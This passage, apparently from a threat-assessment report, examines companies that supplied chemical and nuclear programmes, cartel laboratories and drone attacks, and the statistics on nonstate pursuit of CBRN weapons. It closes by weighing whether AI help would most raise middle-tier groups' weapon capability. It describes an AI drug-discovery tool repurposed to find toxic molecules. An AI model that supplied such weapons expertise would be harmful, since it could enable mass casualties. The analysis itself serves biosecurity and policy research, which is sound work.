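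### Alcolac and the limits of asking no questions

One of those companies was Alcolac International, a Baltimore manufacturer. In the spring of 1988, US Customs set up a sting, described in the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Got Water, Not Nerve Gas Ingredient*. Officers let a shipment leave for the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas with water in the drums instead of the chemical. The operation gave them evidence against the people who had arranged the sale and led them to six other illegal shipments to Iran or Iraq. Prosecutors charged the company and three brokers.

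Alcolac agreed to plead guilty to one count of breaking US export law by "knowingly" selling a restricted substance to a foreign country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probers Charge 2 in Sale of Poison Gas Ingredient*. Iraqi Kurds living abroad later sued the company over the gas attacks and lost. The appeals court found that they had failed to show any intention to help commit atrocities, according to the Associated Press' *Court Affirms Dismissal of Poison-Gas Lawsuit*. It also agreed that a corporation cannot be liable under the Torture Victim Protection Act, the law they had relied on. A company can therefore know that a sale is illegal and still avoid learning, or at least recording, what the buyer will do with the goods.

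Zanders describes a more innocent exporter, the Belgian subsidiary of Phillips Petroleum. It sold the same ingredient to Iraq in 1983, when Belgium had no export controls on chemicals and nobody had yet reported the gas attacks. The company stopped deliveries in 1984 after learning that Iraq was using mustard gas, before any law required it to. One of its vice-presidents told a Belgian parliamentary inquiry that orders of this size were common in agricultural chemicals, but a scientist at the US Department of Agriculture doubted that farming used the substance. Phillips apparently accepted an explanation that a specialist in the customer's supposed trade would have questioned.

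In 2022 German authorities searched a group of chemical companies, including Riol Chemie. The Arms Control Association's *Germany Investigates Firms Chemical Exports* (2022) says investigators suspected Riol of sending more than 30 shipments of dual-use chemicals and laboratory equipment without permits to a Russian company over three and a half years. Two German broadcasters and a newspaper first reported the case. The reports did not establish that anyone had used the goods in a weapon.

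### Project Coast and its companies

South Africa's apartheid government created companies specifically to hide a weapons programme, whereas Imhausen and Alcolac had ordinary businesses before they broke the law. The secret chemical and biological programme, called Project Coast, ran from 1981 to 1995. *Project Coast*, a history from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), draws on evidence from a criminal trial and describes a "myriad of front companies" operating outside normal political, military and financial controls. The programme's official purpose was defensive equipment and better means of crowd control, but in practice it concentrated on poisons for assassinating the state's enemies.

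The South African army set up Delta G Scientific in April 1982 to take over its chemical work, according to NTI's *South Africa Chemical Overview*, and the biological work went to Roodeplaat Research Laboratories. Bale's *South Africa Project Coast* explains that the army paid these companies through "private" bank accounts opened for the purpose, and that the programme also used commercial firms and university laboratories. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era abuses, found that the military's surgeon-general had only nominal control of the programme. Wouter Basson, an army doctor, led the project. A South African court acquitted him of all charges in 2002, so the programme's existence is much better established than any individual's criminal responsibility for it.

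While the army owned them, these companies were arms of a state and fell outside the middle tier. That changed in the early 1990s, when the government privatised them. The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, reported that leading figures in the programme obtained state assets worth more than 50 million rand for as little as 350,000 rand, which drew the attention of the state's investigators of serious economic crime. For a time, laboratories that had worked on poisons were in private hands, and some of their owners had done that work themselves. Although the new owners seem to have wanted the money, this is the closest any of these cases comes to a private company with its own weapons expertise.

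A government can also buy into an existing company as cover instead of setting one up. In 1987 Iraq secretly acquired half of H+H Metalform, a German company that then became an important supplier to its missile and uranium-enrichment programmes, according to exportcontrols.info's *H+H Metalform*. More recently, the U.S. Department of Justice indicted five men for allegedly running front companies between 2014 and 2019 to buy American goods for two Pakistani organisations, one of them the country's atomic energy commission. Nonstate groups can use companies in these ways too. Aum bought land and supplies through its own companies, and a cartel or militia could do the same with the help of a businessman who appears legitimate.

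### The Khan network and its contractors

A.Q. Khan's network, one of the engineering projects in Ackerman's comparison, sold Libya much of what it needed for a nuclear programme. Khan supplied knowledge from Pakistan's programme, and private companies did much of the manufacturing. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the network chose each workshop based on the part needed and the machines and materials required to make it. German prosecutors alleged that the Libyan work went to firms in South Africa, Malaysia, Turkey and Switzerland, according to Dawn's *Briton accused of helping Libya build N-bomb*.

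The best-known contractor was SCOPE, a precision engineering company in Malaysia. Its parent, a publicly traded oil and gas group, said SCOPE had sent four consignments to a company in Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003, according to OODA Loop's *Malaysian Company Tied to Nuclear Trade Network*. Investigators later diverted a ship bound for Libya to an Italian port and found SCOPE parts on board. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rogues' gallery* (2006) lists others who allegedly took part, including the managing director of a Dubai business group and the president of a Swiss vacuum technology company. A workshop can machine one component from a drawing without knowing what the finished equipment does, so only the people placing the orders need to understand the whole project.

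Courts had trouble with these cases. Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, admitted advising Libya on the piping for an enrichment plant, and in 2008 a German court sentenced him to five and a half years in prison, according to Trend's *German engineer given jail for nuclear deal with Libya* (2008). His lawyers expected him to be released immediately because of time already served. The Arms Control Association counts him among the members of the Khan network whom Germany punished, but Deutsche Welle's *Nuclear Advice* reported that the prosecutor in his case said he had not belonged to it. Membership in a network of contractors is hard to define because someone can sell it one piece of expertise without joining.

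In Switzerland, the engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco reached a plea bargain. The sons were sentenced to 50 and 41 months, less than they had already spent in custody, and their father received a suspended sentence of 24 months, according to The Express Tribune. They were treated leniently partly because they had helped the CIA break up the network, according to Dawn's *Swiss nuke smugglers who aided CIA avoid more jail*. The Swiss government had also destroyed files relating to their work for Khan. In *Closing the Tinners Swiss Criminal Case*, the Institute for Science and International Security welcomed the bargain but wanted both governments to keep watching the family because they might still have secret designs.

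Armed groups could copy Khan's use of contractors, since precision workshops take orders from all over the world. His expertise would be much harder to replace. He had helped build a working programme and knew what to order, and a middle-tier group by definition has nobody like him.

### A drug company's thought experiment

Companies may also hold a dangerous capability without noticing it. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to look for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. In 2020 it was invited to speak at an international conference on chemical and biological weapons about how someone might misuse such software, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Drug developers normally use toxicity predictions to avoid harmful molecules. To prepare the talk, the company's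 researchers considered what would happen if someone used the software to look for them instead.

They then tried it on a computer and found that it worked. Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and a colleague from the company reported the result in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). They described their firm as very small and one of many hundreds using similar software, and asked, "How many of them have even considered repurposing, or misuse, possibilities?" King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* quotes them calling the experience "a wake-up call".

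The experiment involved no laboratory work. To turn a list of molecules into a weapon, somebody would still have to make a substance, confirm its effects and find a way to use it, and Aum got stuck on production with an agent that chemists had known about for decades. Nobody at the company wanted to do any of this. But the case weakens the common assumption in threat modeling that people who hold a dangerous capability know they have it. A company that has never thought about misuse has little reason to restrict which employees can run its software, or to wonder why a new client wants a particular analysis.

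### Whether companies belong among the attackers

None of these companies sought a weapon for its own use. Imhausen, van Anraat and Khan's contractors sold to governments, and Project Coast's companies belonged to one. Ryngaert, in *Dealing with organisations and corporations*, finds that private organisations involved in historical injustices also tend to assist or conspire with governments and seldom act entirely alone. He warns that scholars have not widely documented the role of corporations.

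The motive was mostly money. Hippenstiel-Imhausen's company was in financial trouble, van Anraat's judges called him greedy, and Project Coast's managers profited from privatisation. A business that depends on sales has little to gain from a chemical attack and would probably not survive the investigation. There is therefore little reason to expect an ordinary company, acting as a company, to carry out an attack.

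These cases are a biased sample, because they came to light largely through export laws and the work of customs and intelligence officials looking for goods going to hostile governments. Those officials are less likely to notice a company that keeps everything on its own premises and exports nothing. Even so, an accident or attack could reasonably be expected to have exposed such a company by now. Aum's businesses are the obvious example, but they existed to serve a cult, which supplied the motive. The more plausible danger is that someone with a motive takes over a company, founds one, or works inside one. Iraq secretly bought half of H+H Metalform, which shows how little a company's staff or customers might notice.

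Intelligence services were central to the Imhausen and Khan cases, customs officers caught Alcolac, and journalists forced the German government to act over Rabta. Customer checks did much less to expose these companies. Siemens and ITT both believed they were supplying a legitimate business in Hong Kong, according to The Week's *How Western companies sneakily sold chemical weapons components to Syria and Iraq*. Germany tightened its export laws after the Rabta affair, but German businessmen still sold Libya equipment for chemical weapons during the 1990s. One of them received a two-year suspended sentence in 2008, eleven years after two accomplices went to prison, according to Deutsche Welle's *German Sentenced Over Libyan Weapons Deal* (2008).

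### Companies as a source of expertise

The stronger reason to include companies in a threat model is that they can supply what other groups lack. Imhausen's know-how contract was worth roughly $34 million in 2026 dollars, about half of what Aum spent on its sarin programme by Zhang's figure. Aum could have afforded the know-how, though not the whole $150 million project. Lerch also sold advice, which a prosecutor quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *German engineer guilty of helping Libya with nukes* called "highly exclusive special knowledge".

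No supplier in these cases sold such knowledge to a cult, a cartel or a militia. A government can offer a seller a believable civilian purpose, steady payments and some protection from the law, and few executives would knowingly take the same risk for a doomsday sect. Aum tried and failed to recruit Russian weapons engineers. A front company could partly overcome sellers' reluctance by hiding who the customer is, as Imhausen's front company did with Imhausen's suppliers.

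Libya still depended on its foreign suppliers after buying their expertise. When American and German experts compared their assessments in January 1989, they agreed that Libya could neither repair damage to the Rabta plant nor finish building it without outside help, despite having spent years and a great deal of money on the project. The judge in Lerch's case said Libya had also been a good distance from an atomic weapon. Suppliers could easily hand over documents and drawings, but much of the tacit knowledge stayed with the foreign engineers, whom a customer would have needed on site for a long time.

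An AI system that could answer some of the questions Libya paid Imhausen to answer would therefore be cheaper than a corrupt supplier, without the risk that the supplier would get nervous. The 1985 tip began with specialists who doubted what their customer had told them. A group that gets its advice from a model involves fewer people who might become suspicious, unless the developer is watching for the same signs. The group would still have to buy equipment and materials from companies that can refuse, and do the work that Libya could not finish alone even with a government's money.

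## Drug cartels, and why most capable groups hold back

Mexico's large drug cartels already have much of what Libya had to buy from abroad. They run hidden laboratories in several countries, train the people who work in them, and get chemicals in bulk from foreign suppliers. Few groups in the middle tier have more industrial capacity, but there is no good public evidence that any cartel has tried to build a weapon that could kill on a large scale. A lack of weapons expertise is part of the explanation, but a lack of motive is probably a larger part.

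### Laboratories, workers and suppliers

According to the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA)'s *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2025), the Sinaloa Cartel has tens of thousands of members, associates and helpers, who work in decentralised networks in at least 40 countries. Its laboratories produce millions of fentanyl pills and thousands of pounds of fentanyl powder a year, as well as tons of methamphetamine. Its main rival, the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, has a similar reach and a franchise-like command structure. Even a regional group, the New Michoacán Family, makes tons of methamphetamine every month in the state of Guerrero. Methamphetamine the DEA tested in 2025 was nearly 97% pure on average, which suggests that the producers can control quality at scale.

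The DEA has an interest in describing its opponents as formidable, and the quantities it seizes are a poor measure of output because they also depend on police effort. In 2024 the agency seized almost 10 tonnes of fentanyl and 61.1 million fake pills, both much less than the year before. Semanario ZETA's *DEA declara prioridad máxima al Cártel de Sinaloa y al CJNG* (2026) put the agency's seizures under the Trump administration, then about 17 months old, at 14 tonnes and 62 million pills. That is close to the 2024 rate for fentanyl and slower for pills. Whether output is rising or falling, these quantities are industrial in scale.

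In testimony to the US Senate's narcotics caucus, Felbab-Brown (2026), who studies armed groups at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, described industrial-scale methamphetamine laboratories that the Sinaloa Cartel has set up in Europe and Africa. To staff the European laboratories, Mexican cartels first try to persuade or force members of the Mexican diaspora, such as relatives of their own members, to work there. If that fails, they send cooks and logistics staff from Mexico, often for only a few weeks, and replace them when their visas run out. The cartels have also worked with chemists in the Netherlands, Belgium and Spain to make unusually potent cocaine, and in Colombia they placed supervisors in other people's laboratories to improve the product.

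The cartels therefore spread tacit knowledge by having experienced people work alongside beginners, much as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes in weapons programmes. Unlike Aum Shinrikyo, they do this across borders and with outsiders. Felbab-Brown calls the arrangement a leap of faith, because European partners who have learned the work have little reason to keep paying the Mexicans. The cartels could train weapon makers the same way, but only if someone in the organisation already knew how to make the weapon.

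The cartels depend on raw materials from companies in China and India, which they reach through brokers and freight forwarders. Felbab-Brown traces the Sinaloa Cartel's business ties with Chinese criminal groups to the early 2000s. The cartels' dependence on foreign suppliers is a weakness, because governments can put pressure on the suppliers that they could never put on the cartels.

### Submersibles and armed drones

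Traffickers also design or adapt their own transport. Felbab-Brown reports that they widely use submersibles to carry cocaine to Europe. Most "narco-submarines" are semi-submersibles, which travel with a small part of the hull above water. The FARC's vessels were among the successful projects in Ackerman's comparison, so this is a mature technology. Felbab-Brown expects traffickers to turn next to unmanned boats and to aerial drones that can carry heavier loads over longer distances.

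Armed drones are newer, and the evidence for them is strong because it includes admissions by the Mexican government, which is fighting the cartels. KEDT (2026), a public broadcaster in Texas, reviewed the official statements. In April 2021 Mexico's defence secretary acknowledged drone attacks with explosives in at least three states, including an attack that wounded two police officers. In August 2024 the army admitted for the first time that cartel drones had killed soldiers. In October 2025 three drones hit a state prosecutor's office in Baja California and damaged vehicles.

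NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska Omaha, analysed public reports of such attacks from 2021 to 2025. According to the trade news site DroneXL (2026), the centre attributed 42 attacks, about 19% of the total, to the Jalisco cartel and 136 to unidentified groups. That implies a total of roughly 220 attacks, about six in ten of them by unidentified groups. The Jalisco cartel accounts for about half of the attacks with a known perpetrator, but it may just be the easiest to recognise.

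Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026) summarises a webinar in which NCITE's researchers described drones as commodities to the cartels and argued that shooting them down is not enough. The researchers want to identify where the cartels depend on commercial sellers, shipping and technical expertise. Drones suit the cartels for the same reason that mortars suited the Provisional IRA. A local gang can buy a drone, learn to use it in its own fights and see at once whether it worked.

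### Reports of toxic payloads

A few reports also allege that drones have dropped toxic substances. The best known concerns Coahuayana, a municipality in Michoacán. *The CJNG Adopts Chemical Explosives To Break Through In Michoacán* (Sol Prendido, 2024) relayed Mexican press coverage of it on Borderland Beat, a blog about the cartels. A local monitoring group, the Apatzingán Human Security Observatory, alleged that more than 100 Jalisco gunmen entered the municipality on 3 April 2024 and that drones dropped explosives and suffocating chemicals. It reported gunshot injuries and poisonings, and said residents had fled three settlements.

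The report that the cartel attacked Coahuayana is credible, since the mayor was supervising a deployment of soldiers and National Guard there within days. The evidence that the cartel used chemicals is weak. The observatory identified no substance, and it made the allegation while asking the government to send help, which gave it a reason to make the attack sound as alarming as possible. The magazine *Proceso* reported symptoms consistent with an irritant, but smoke and explosives can also make people cough. Another outlet reported that toxic substances had turned up in devices found in the area since December 2022. That would be better evidence, but Sol Prendido's report names no laboratory or agency that tested them.

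Bunker (2025), who researches cartel weapons, gives a more considered judgement in *Cártel de Jalisco Nueva Generación (CJNG) Improvised Chemical Weapons Use*. He accepts that the Jalisco cartel has used toxic payloads but describes the use as "still relatively rare", with very few instances over about two and a half years, and thinks the main purpose was to frighten people. His judgement makes it more likely that some of the incidents were real, but if he relied on the same press reports, his note does not independently confirm them.

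On this evidence, cartel members have probably added something toxic to an explosive device on occasion. It is much less certain what the substance was or whether it added to the harm done by the explosive. Nothing in these reports suggests a research programme, a purpose-made warfare agent or an attempt at mass casualties. If the incidents were real, they resemble the Tamil Tigers' use of chlorine more than Aum's use of sarin.

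Poisonings from the cartels' ordinary business are better documented. Felbab-Brown reports that cartels have put methamphetamine and fentanyl into products that look like legal medicines and are sold to foreign tourists in Mexico. These products can kill, but the cartels make them for profit and gain nothing when a customer dies.

### Terrorists and weapons of mass destruction

In 2025 the US government applied two labels to the cartels and their main product that it had previously kept for other kinds of threat. The first designated the groups as terrorist organisations. According to White & Case's *United States designates eight cartels and transnational criminal organizations*, President Donald Trump ordered the process to begin on 20 January, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio designated eight groups on 6 February, with effect from 20 February. The State Department's *Designation of International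 Cartels* (2025) lists six Mexican groups, including the Sinaloa and Jalisco cartels, as well as Tren de Aragua, which began in a Venezuelan prison, and MS-13, a gang founded in Los Angeles.

Governments normally apply the terrorist label to groups such as al-Qaeda that commit violence for political ends. The Watch's *U.S. designates six Mexican and two Latin American cartels* notes that it is unusual for groups that want money, and reports the government's view that their international operations and violent expansion justify it. The immediate financial effect was limited because seven of the eight groups were already under US sanctions that froze their assets, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity. The designations mattered more for those who deal with the groups, because knowingly giving material support to a designated terrorist organisation is a crime under US law. A company that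 pays a cartel for protection or sells to one of its fronts now runs a much larger legal risk.

The second label came on 15 December 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14367, designating illicit fentanyl and the main chemicals used to make it as weapons of mass destruction (Federal Register, 2025). *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (White House, 2025) describes illicit fentanyl as "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic". The order covers only fentanyl made, distributed or held for sale illegally, so hospitals are unaffected.

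The order directs the attorney general to pursue traffickers with charges and longer sentences, and the State and Treasury departments to go after their assets and banks. The defense secretary and the attorney general must decide whether the threat warrants lending military resources to the Justice Department, and the military must add fentanyl to its plans for chemical incidents at home. The Department of Homeland Security must look for smuggling networks using intelligence normally used against weapons proliferation.

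The best argument for the label is the death toll. Synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, killed 52,385 people in the United States in the year to October 2024, according to provisional figures in the DEA's assessment, even after a fall of a third. No chemical attack by a nonstate group has killed close to that many people. In *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction*, the DEA's administrator, Cole (2025), called the drug "a mass-casualty threat, not a routine narcotics case". The order also warns that organised adversaries could use fentanyl in a concentrated terrorist attack. Another argument is practical. Officials who track weapons suppliers know how to follow shipments through brokers and front companies, and fentanyl's ingredients travel in much the same way.

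Critics object mostly to what the label might permit. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl ‘Weapon of Mass Destruction’* (2025) warns of militarised policing and abusive military action when overdoses call for public health measures. Beck's *Executive Order Designates Fentanyl as Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025) notes that the order came during a controversy over US strikes on boats from Venezuela that allegedly carried drugs. The fact-checker PolitiFact pointed out that most fentanyl in the United States comes from Mexico, not Venezuela. One expert it interviewed thought the order could provide a "political hook for military action" but doubted that a president needed one, given the broad powers that earlier presidents had claimed.

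The label's main fault, for a threat model, is that it combines two different dangers. Overdose deaths come from a trade in which the buyer wants the drug and the seller wants the buyer to come back. A terrorist attack would need a group that wanted to kill strangers and had a workable way to do it. The order refers only to the "potential" for such an attack and cites no case in which a cartel tried one. The death toll is strong evidence of how much harm the drug can do, but it isn't evidence of whether a cartel intends to attack anyone with it. An analyst who counted every fentanyl laboratory as a weapons plant would be unable to pick out a real one.

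### What a cartel would lose

Felbab-Brown describes some of the cartels' operations in Mexico as close to internal warfare. But the same groups behave very peacefully in the United States, where they are the leading wholesale suppliers of drugs, and they send a few logistics and corruption specialists, not gunmen, to Europe, Africa and the Asia-Pacific. She attributes much of this to fear of the authorities. The Sinaloa Cartel restrains its members wherever it expects law enforcement to respond with crushing force.

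A mass-casualty attack would bring a response far beyond anything the cartels have faced, and their leaders already have reason to worry. *Cartel Decapitation Disrupts Fentanyl Supply Chains* (2026), from NSDPI, a security policy institute at the University of Virginia, appeared after the killing of the Jalisco cartel's leader, Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, in February 2026. It discusses the 2023 capture of Ovidio Guzmán López, which destabilised the Sinaloa Cartel and coincided with the first sustained fall in US deaths from synthetic opioids. The timing does not prove that his capture caused the fall, but cartel leaders can see the damage to the organisation.

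An attack would also ruin a cartel's business. According to the DEA, the Sinaloa Cartel moves drugs into the United States mainly through official border crossings in California and Arizona, hidden among lawful traffic. If the United States closed or tightly restricted those crossings after an attack, the cartel would lose its best route, and rivals who lost their own routes would blame it. Chinese suppliers and money launderers would also have reason to drop such a dangerous customer. A company has similar reasons for restraint, and less experience of surviving a police crackdown.

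The cartels also depend on local workers, drivers, neighbours who say nothing, and officials who take bribes. An official who will ignore a drug shipment may not ignore preparations for mass murder, which could also kill the official's family. After the April 2024 attack in Coahuayana, residents blocked a federal highway to force the government to act. They were protesting the whole assault, not only the alleged chemicals, but a group trying to hold territory does not want that kind of attention.

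Such a weapon would also do little for a cartel. Guns, bribes and explosive drones already let it frighten officials and take territory from rivals, without years of research. The Islamic State, by contrast, made mustard gas even though it governed a large population and presumably needed some local tolerance. It was already at war with most of its neighbours and several great powers, so they had little left to threaten it with. Aum Shinrikyo is the exception in motive, because its leader wanted such a weapon from the start.

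### What could change the calculation

All of this assumes that the people who would lose most from an attack decide whether to carry it out. That assumption is weaker than it looks, because both of the largest cartels are loose organisations. A local commander in a franchise can gain from winning a battle while the leadership suffers most of the consequences. The alleged toxic payloads in Michoacán fit a local commander's decision better than a strategy set by the leadership.

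War with a rival is the most plausible route to more such incidents. NDU Press (2018), the US National Defense University's publisher, lists several reasons besides mass killing that nonstate groups seek these weapons, including keeping an enemy out of an area and gaining status over rivals. A cartel might have any of these aims in a contested municipality. But a crude, frightening weapon that it can use soon suits these aims better than an advanced one that takes years to develop.

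Splits within cartels could weaken restraint further. Two factions of the Sinaloa Cartel have fought each other since September 2024, the Gulf Cartel has broken into several groups, and Oseguera's death may divide the Jalisco cartel. A splinter faction that has lost its routes and its bribed officials has less to protect, and may want to prove itself. It would usually also have less money and fewer skilled people, so the groups with the weakest reasons for restraint would tend to be among the less capable. A faction that kept its laboratories and chemists when it broke away would be a worrying exception.

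A cartel might also threaten a state to stop an extradition or a military campaign. The strike on the Baja California prosecutor's office shows that criminal groups are willing to attack the authorities directly. A group with known laboratories could make a believable threat without having a weapon, but a government that believed it would have strong reason to attack first. Harsher US policy could deter such threats by making it more dangerous to provoke Washington. It could also encourage them, because leaders whom the United States already treats as terrorists with weapons of mass destruction may think they have less to lose. No direct evidence yet shows which effect is stronger.

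Finally, an outside sponsor could supply the motive. Felbab-Brown warns that as the cartels spread they are more likely to meet terrorist organisations looking for partners, or hostile states such as Russia, whose intelligence services make extensive use of criminal groups. She does not report any deal over chemical or biological weapons. A sponsor could give a cartel what it lacks by offering money, expertise and perhaps protection. The deal would still be bad for the cartel unless the fee were enormous or the sponsor could hide who was responsible. It is easier to imagine a cartel smuggling a package without knowing its contents than making a weapon to order.

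### Who has used or sought these weapons

START maintains a database of incidents involving nonstate actors and CBRN weapons. Ackerman, Bale and colleagues (2014), in *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries*, used it and other public sources to build a second database that lists perpetrators instead of incidents and covers only chemical and biological cases. They found 373 perpetrators, of whom 158 remain unidentified. They analysed the other 215, then repeated the analysis on the 163 "high-certainty" cases left after removing those that rested on uncorroborated allegations or were seriously doubtful for other reasons.

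Lone actors made up 57% of the high-certainty perpetrators. Formal organisations made up about a third, and nearly all of those were terrorist groups. Only two criminal organisations appeared among the 215, and neither was in the high-certainty set. The Coahuayana allegation came a decade later, but by the same rules it would probably have counted in the full set and not in the high-certainty one.

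Criminal motives were the most common kind among perpetrators overall, especially in chemical cases, but large criminal enterprises hardly ever appear. Purely criminal groups made up about a third of the small unaffiliated cells, which the study describes as more open than formal organisations to financial or personal motives. These findings are largely consistent with the idea that profit encourages restraint, because someone who poisons one person for money has no worldwide business to protect.

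Of the 163 high-certainty perpetrators, 97 used an agent. The share was 69% for chemical cases and 25% for biological ones. Ackerman and colleagues found these rates surprisingly high and warned that the sample overrepresents successful attacks, because abandoned plans usually don't make the news. They also checked whether trivial attacks explained the result, and found that 46% of the more serious incidents in START's database still ended in use. "Use" here means only that somebody released an agent with measurable consequences, so these figures do not measure the chance that a group could cause mass casualties.

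Researchers need to compare groups that pursued CBRN weapons with groups that never tried, because a list of perpetrators alone cannot show what distinguishes the two. *Connections Can Be Toxic* (Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer, 2012) used open-source data on terrorist organisations worldwide to test which features of a group and its host country were statistically associated with pursuing these weapons. Organisations with allies were more likely to pursue them, as were those based in authoritarian countries with strong links to the world economy. START's *New study shows alliances and not religious ideology are key* adds that larger organisations were also more likely to do so, while inexperienced ones were less likely to use or try to use such weapons. Religious ideology made no significant difference.

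The result on size matters for the middle tier because it shows that being large and well organised does not make a group cautious. Among terrorist groups, the more capable ones tend to be more interested in these weapons. The cartels' restraint must therefore come from something else, most likely what they want and what they could lose. The result on alliances somewhat supports the worry about sponsors, although it could also mean that ambitious groups attract allies.

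Later studies only partly agree. *Breaking taboos* examined the behaviour and organisation of 140 insurgent groups from 1998 to 2012. Pursuit of CBRN weapons was rare, and groups that attacked cultural sites were more likely to pursue and use them. Perhaps a group willing to break one widely shared taboo is more willing to break another. START's *New study examines factors contributing to CBRN pursuit* reports that the groups most likely to pursue these weapons killed many people, had many allies and operated in wealthy countries, but that these traits did not necessarily help them acquire a weapon.

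The findings differ most on religion. McCann (2021), in *Islamic extremism and CBRN terrorism*, used another database and logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome when the others stay the same. Two of the strongest predictors of pursuit were an Islamic ideology and being an individual rather than a group. The two studies tested somewhat different things. McCann included lone actors and tested one religion's extremists, whereas Asal and colleagues compared organisations and tested religious ideology in general. Every dataset also has so few pursuers that a study can easily miss a real effect, so the earlier result is weak evidence that ideology makes no difference.

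None of these models was built for cartels. A formula based on terrorist groups assumes political aims that cartels mostly lack, so it might wrongly rank the Sinaloa Cartel as a likely pursuer because the cartel is large, has many allies and operates in a country closely tied to the world economy. If researchers now add cartels to their terrorism data because the United States has designated them, the measured link between size and pursuit could weaken even if no group changed its behaviour.

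### What a low base rate can show

A base rate is how often something happens in a defined population over a defined period. For large criminal organisations and mass-casualty weapons, the recorded rate is zero or very close to it. That record should make analysts sceptical of any claim that a particular cartel is building a nerve agent, and it supports spending more effort on groups with a motive than on every group with a laboratory.

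The record cannot support a precise estimate, though. Suppose researchers watched 140 groups for fifteen years and saw no attack of a certain kind. If such attacks happened at random once every five years on average across all the groups, there would still be about a 5% chance (*e*⁻³) of seeing none. The record would therefore be just about compatible with a yearly risk of one in 700 for each group. That risk is tiny for any one group but high for a society that faces all of them, if the attack could kill thousands.

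Missing information adds to the problem. More than 40% of the perpetrators in START's data are unidentified, as are those behind about 60% of the cartel drone attacks. Secret programmes that failed or were abandoned may never come to light. An average also hides how much depends on a single case. In 1990, anyone estimating the risk of a nerve-agent attack by a religious sect would have found no earlier case, yet Aum released sarin within five years.

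Most importantly, a low rate does not show why it is low. If groups held back because the weapons were too hard to make, the rate should rise as the work gets easier, but it should change much less if they had no use for the weapons. Harmouch (2026) emphasizes difficulty, arguing in *The Washington Quarterly* that the technical barriers that once confined these weapons to states are eroding and that governments should rebuild their ability to see the threat coming. Harmouch's main case is al-Qaeda, whose leaders wanted such weapons. The statistical studies cannot settle which explanation is right, since their data largely predate AI systems that could help with the technical work.

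The cartels are a partial test of whether groups hold back because they lack skill. An advanced weapon may well have been beyond them, so its absence proves little about what they wanted. But they handle industrial chemicals every day and could have carried out crude toxic attacks like the Tamil Tigers'. Credible reports of such attacks are few, local and recent, in a conflict where the same groups have used explosive drones some 200 times. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain that pattern, which suggests that better technical advice alone would not make the leadership of a large cartel want a mass-casualty weapon. Such advice could still matter a great deal to a breakaway faction or a sponsor that already wanted one.

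## The argument that AI help matters most in the middle

A cult or breakaway faction that wants a weapon of mass destruction must also be able to make one. The argument for watching this middle tier closely is that AI would raise such a group's chances of succeeding more than those of a lone attacker or a state, but the premises are hard to check.

### The premises

- A weapons project needs both resources and expertise, and plenty of one does not make up for a lack of the other.
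- Novices have neither, states have both, and middle-tier groups have resources but little expertise.
- AI systems supply expertise, but not buildings, materials or staff.

If all of this is true, AI provides the one major thing a middle-tier group lacks. A novice with the same AI system would still have nowhere to work and nobody to help, and a state would learn little that its own scientists didn't already know. But this conclusion is only about capability. Because novices far outnumber cartels and cults, the middle tier adds the most risk only if enough of these groups want such a weapon and their attacks would do much more harm than a novice's.

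Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an article on how falling AI prices could spread dangerous weapons, argues that the cult had plenty of money but "a poor understanding of the weapons it was working with", and that a powerful enough AI could supply the expertise it lacked. The history largely supports this, but the article goes too far in claiming that technical help would have made Aum's weapons many orders of magnitude more lethal, since a lack of expertise was not the cult's only obstacle.

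The premises also fit some weapons better than others. As the article points out, expert advice matters most when expertise is the main cost. A group with free advice on nuclear weapons would still have to pay for enrichment and large-scale manufacturing, which almost nobody in the middle tier could afford.

### Who agrees and who does not

The closest published statement of the argument is in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of research on AI and biology by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026). They write that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but that poor skills and the difficulty of physical work still hold them back. Organised groups can pool skills and infrastructure to turn the same information into operational capacity. States gain less relative to what they can already do.

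But Chan and colleagues add that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms for a state than for a middle-tier group, because a state can combine it with specialists, private data and automated laboratories. They base this comparison on reasoning rather than measurement, and they want evaluators to report uplift separately for each kind of user.

Google DeepMind comes close to the argument in its safety framework. According to Zhang, the company expects "low to medium resourced actors" to get the most uplift with CBRN weapons. That range includes the middle tier, but also people with hardly any resources.

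*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) divides attackers more finely, into novices, highly skilled individuals, groups with tens of researchers and groups with hundreds. The experts it cites expected one kind of AI capability to help everyone except novices, and another to help everyone except the largest groups. They therefore expected both kinds to help groups with tens of researchers, but also skilled people working alone. Both sizes of group include researchers with PhD-level knowledge of biology, which is more expertise than a typical cartel or militia would start with.

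Ackerman and colleagues hold that novices have more to gain from AI help. Some experimental evidence supports them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with AI models did substantially better on computer-based biology problems than novices with only the internet. There are also far more novices than trained biologists. If one person in a million wanted to commit mass murder, a country of 300 million would contain 300 such people, but if 200,000 of its citizens had biology doctorates, the expected number among them would be 0.2.

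Bajema and Zarka reach the opposite conclusion. The experts they interviewed thought technically strong states would gain the most, because they can build their own AI systems and train them on secret data. Nonstate groups would have to rely on public AI models, which would mainly help them find and understand published information. Many experts said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't act on the answers.

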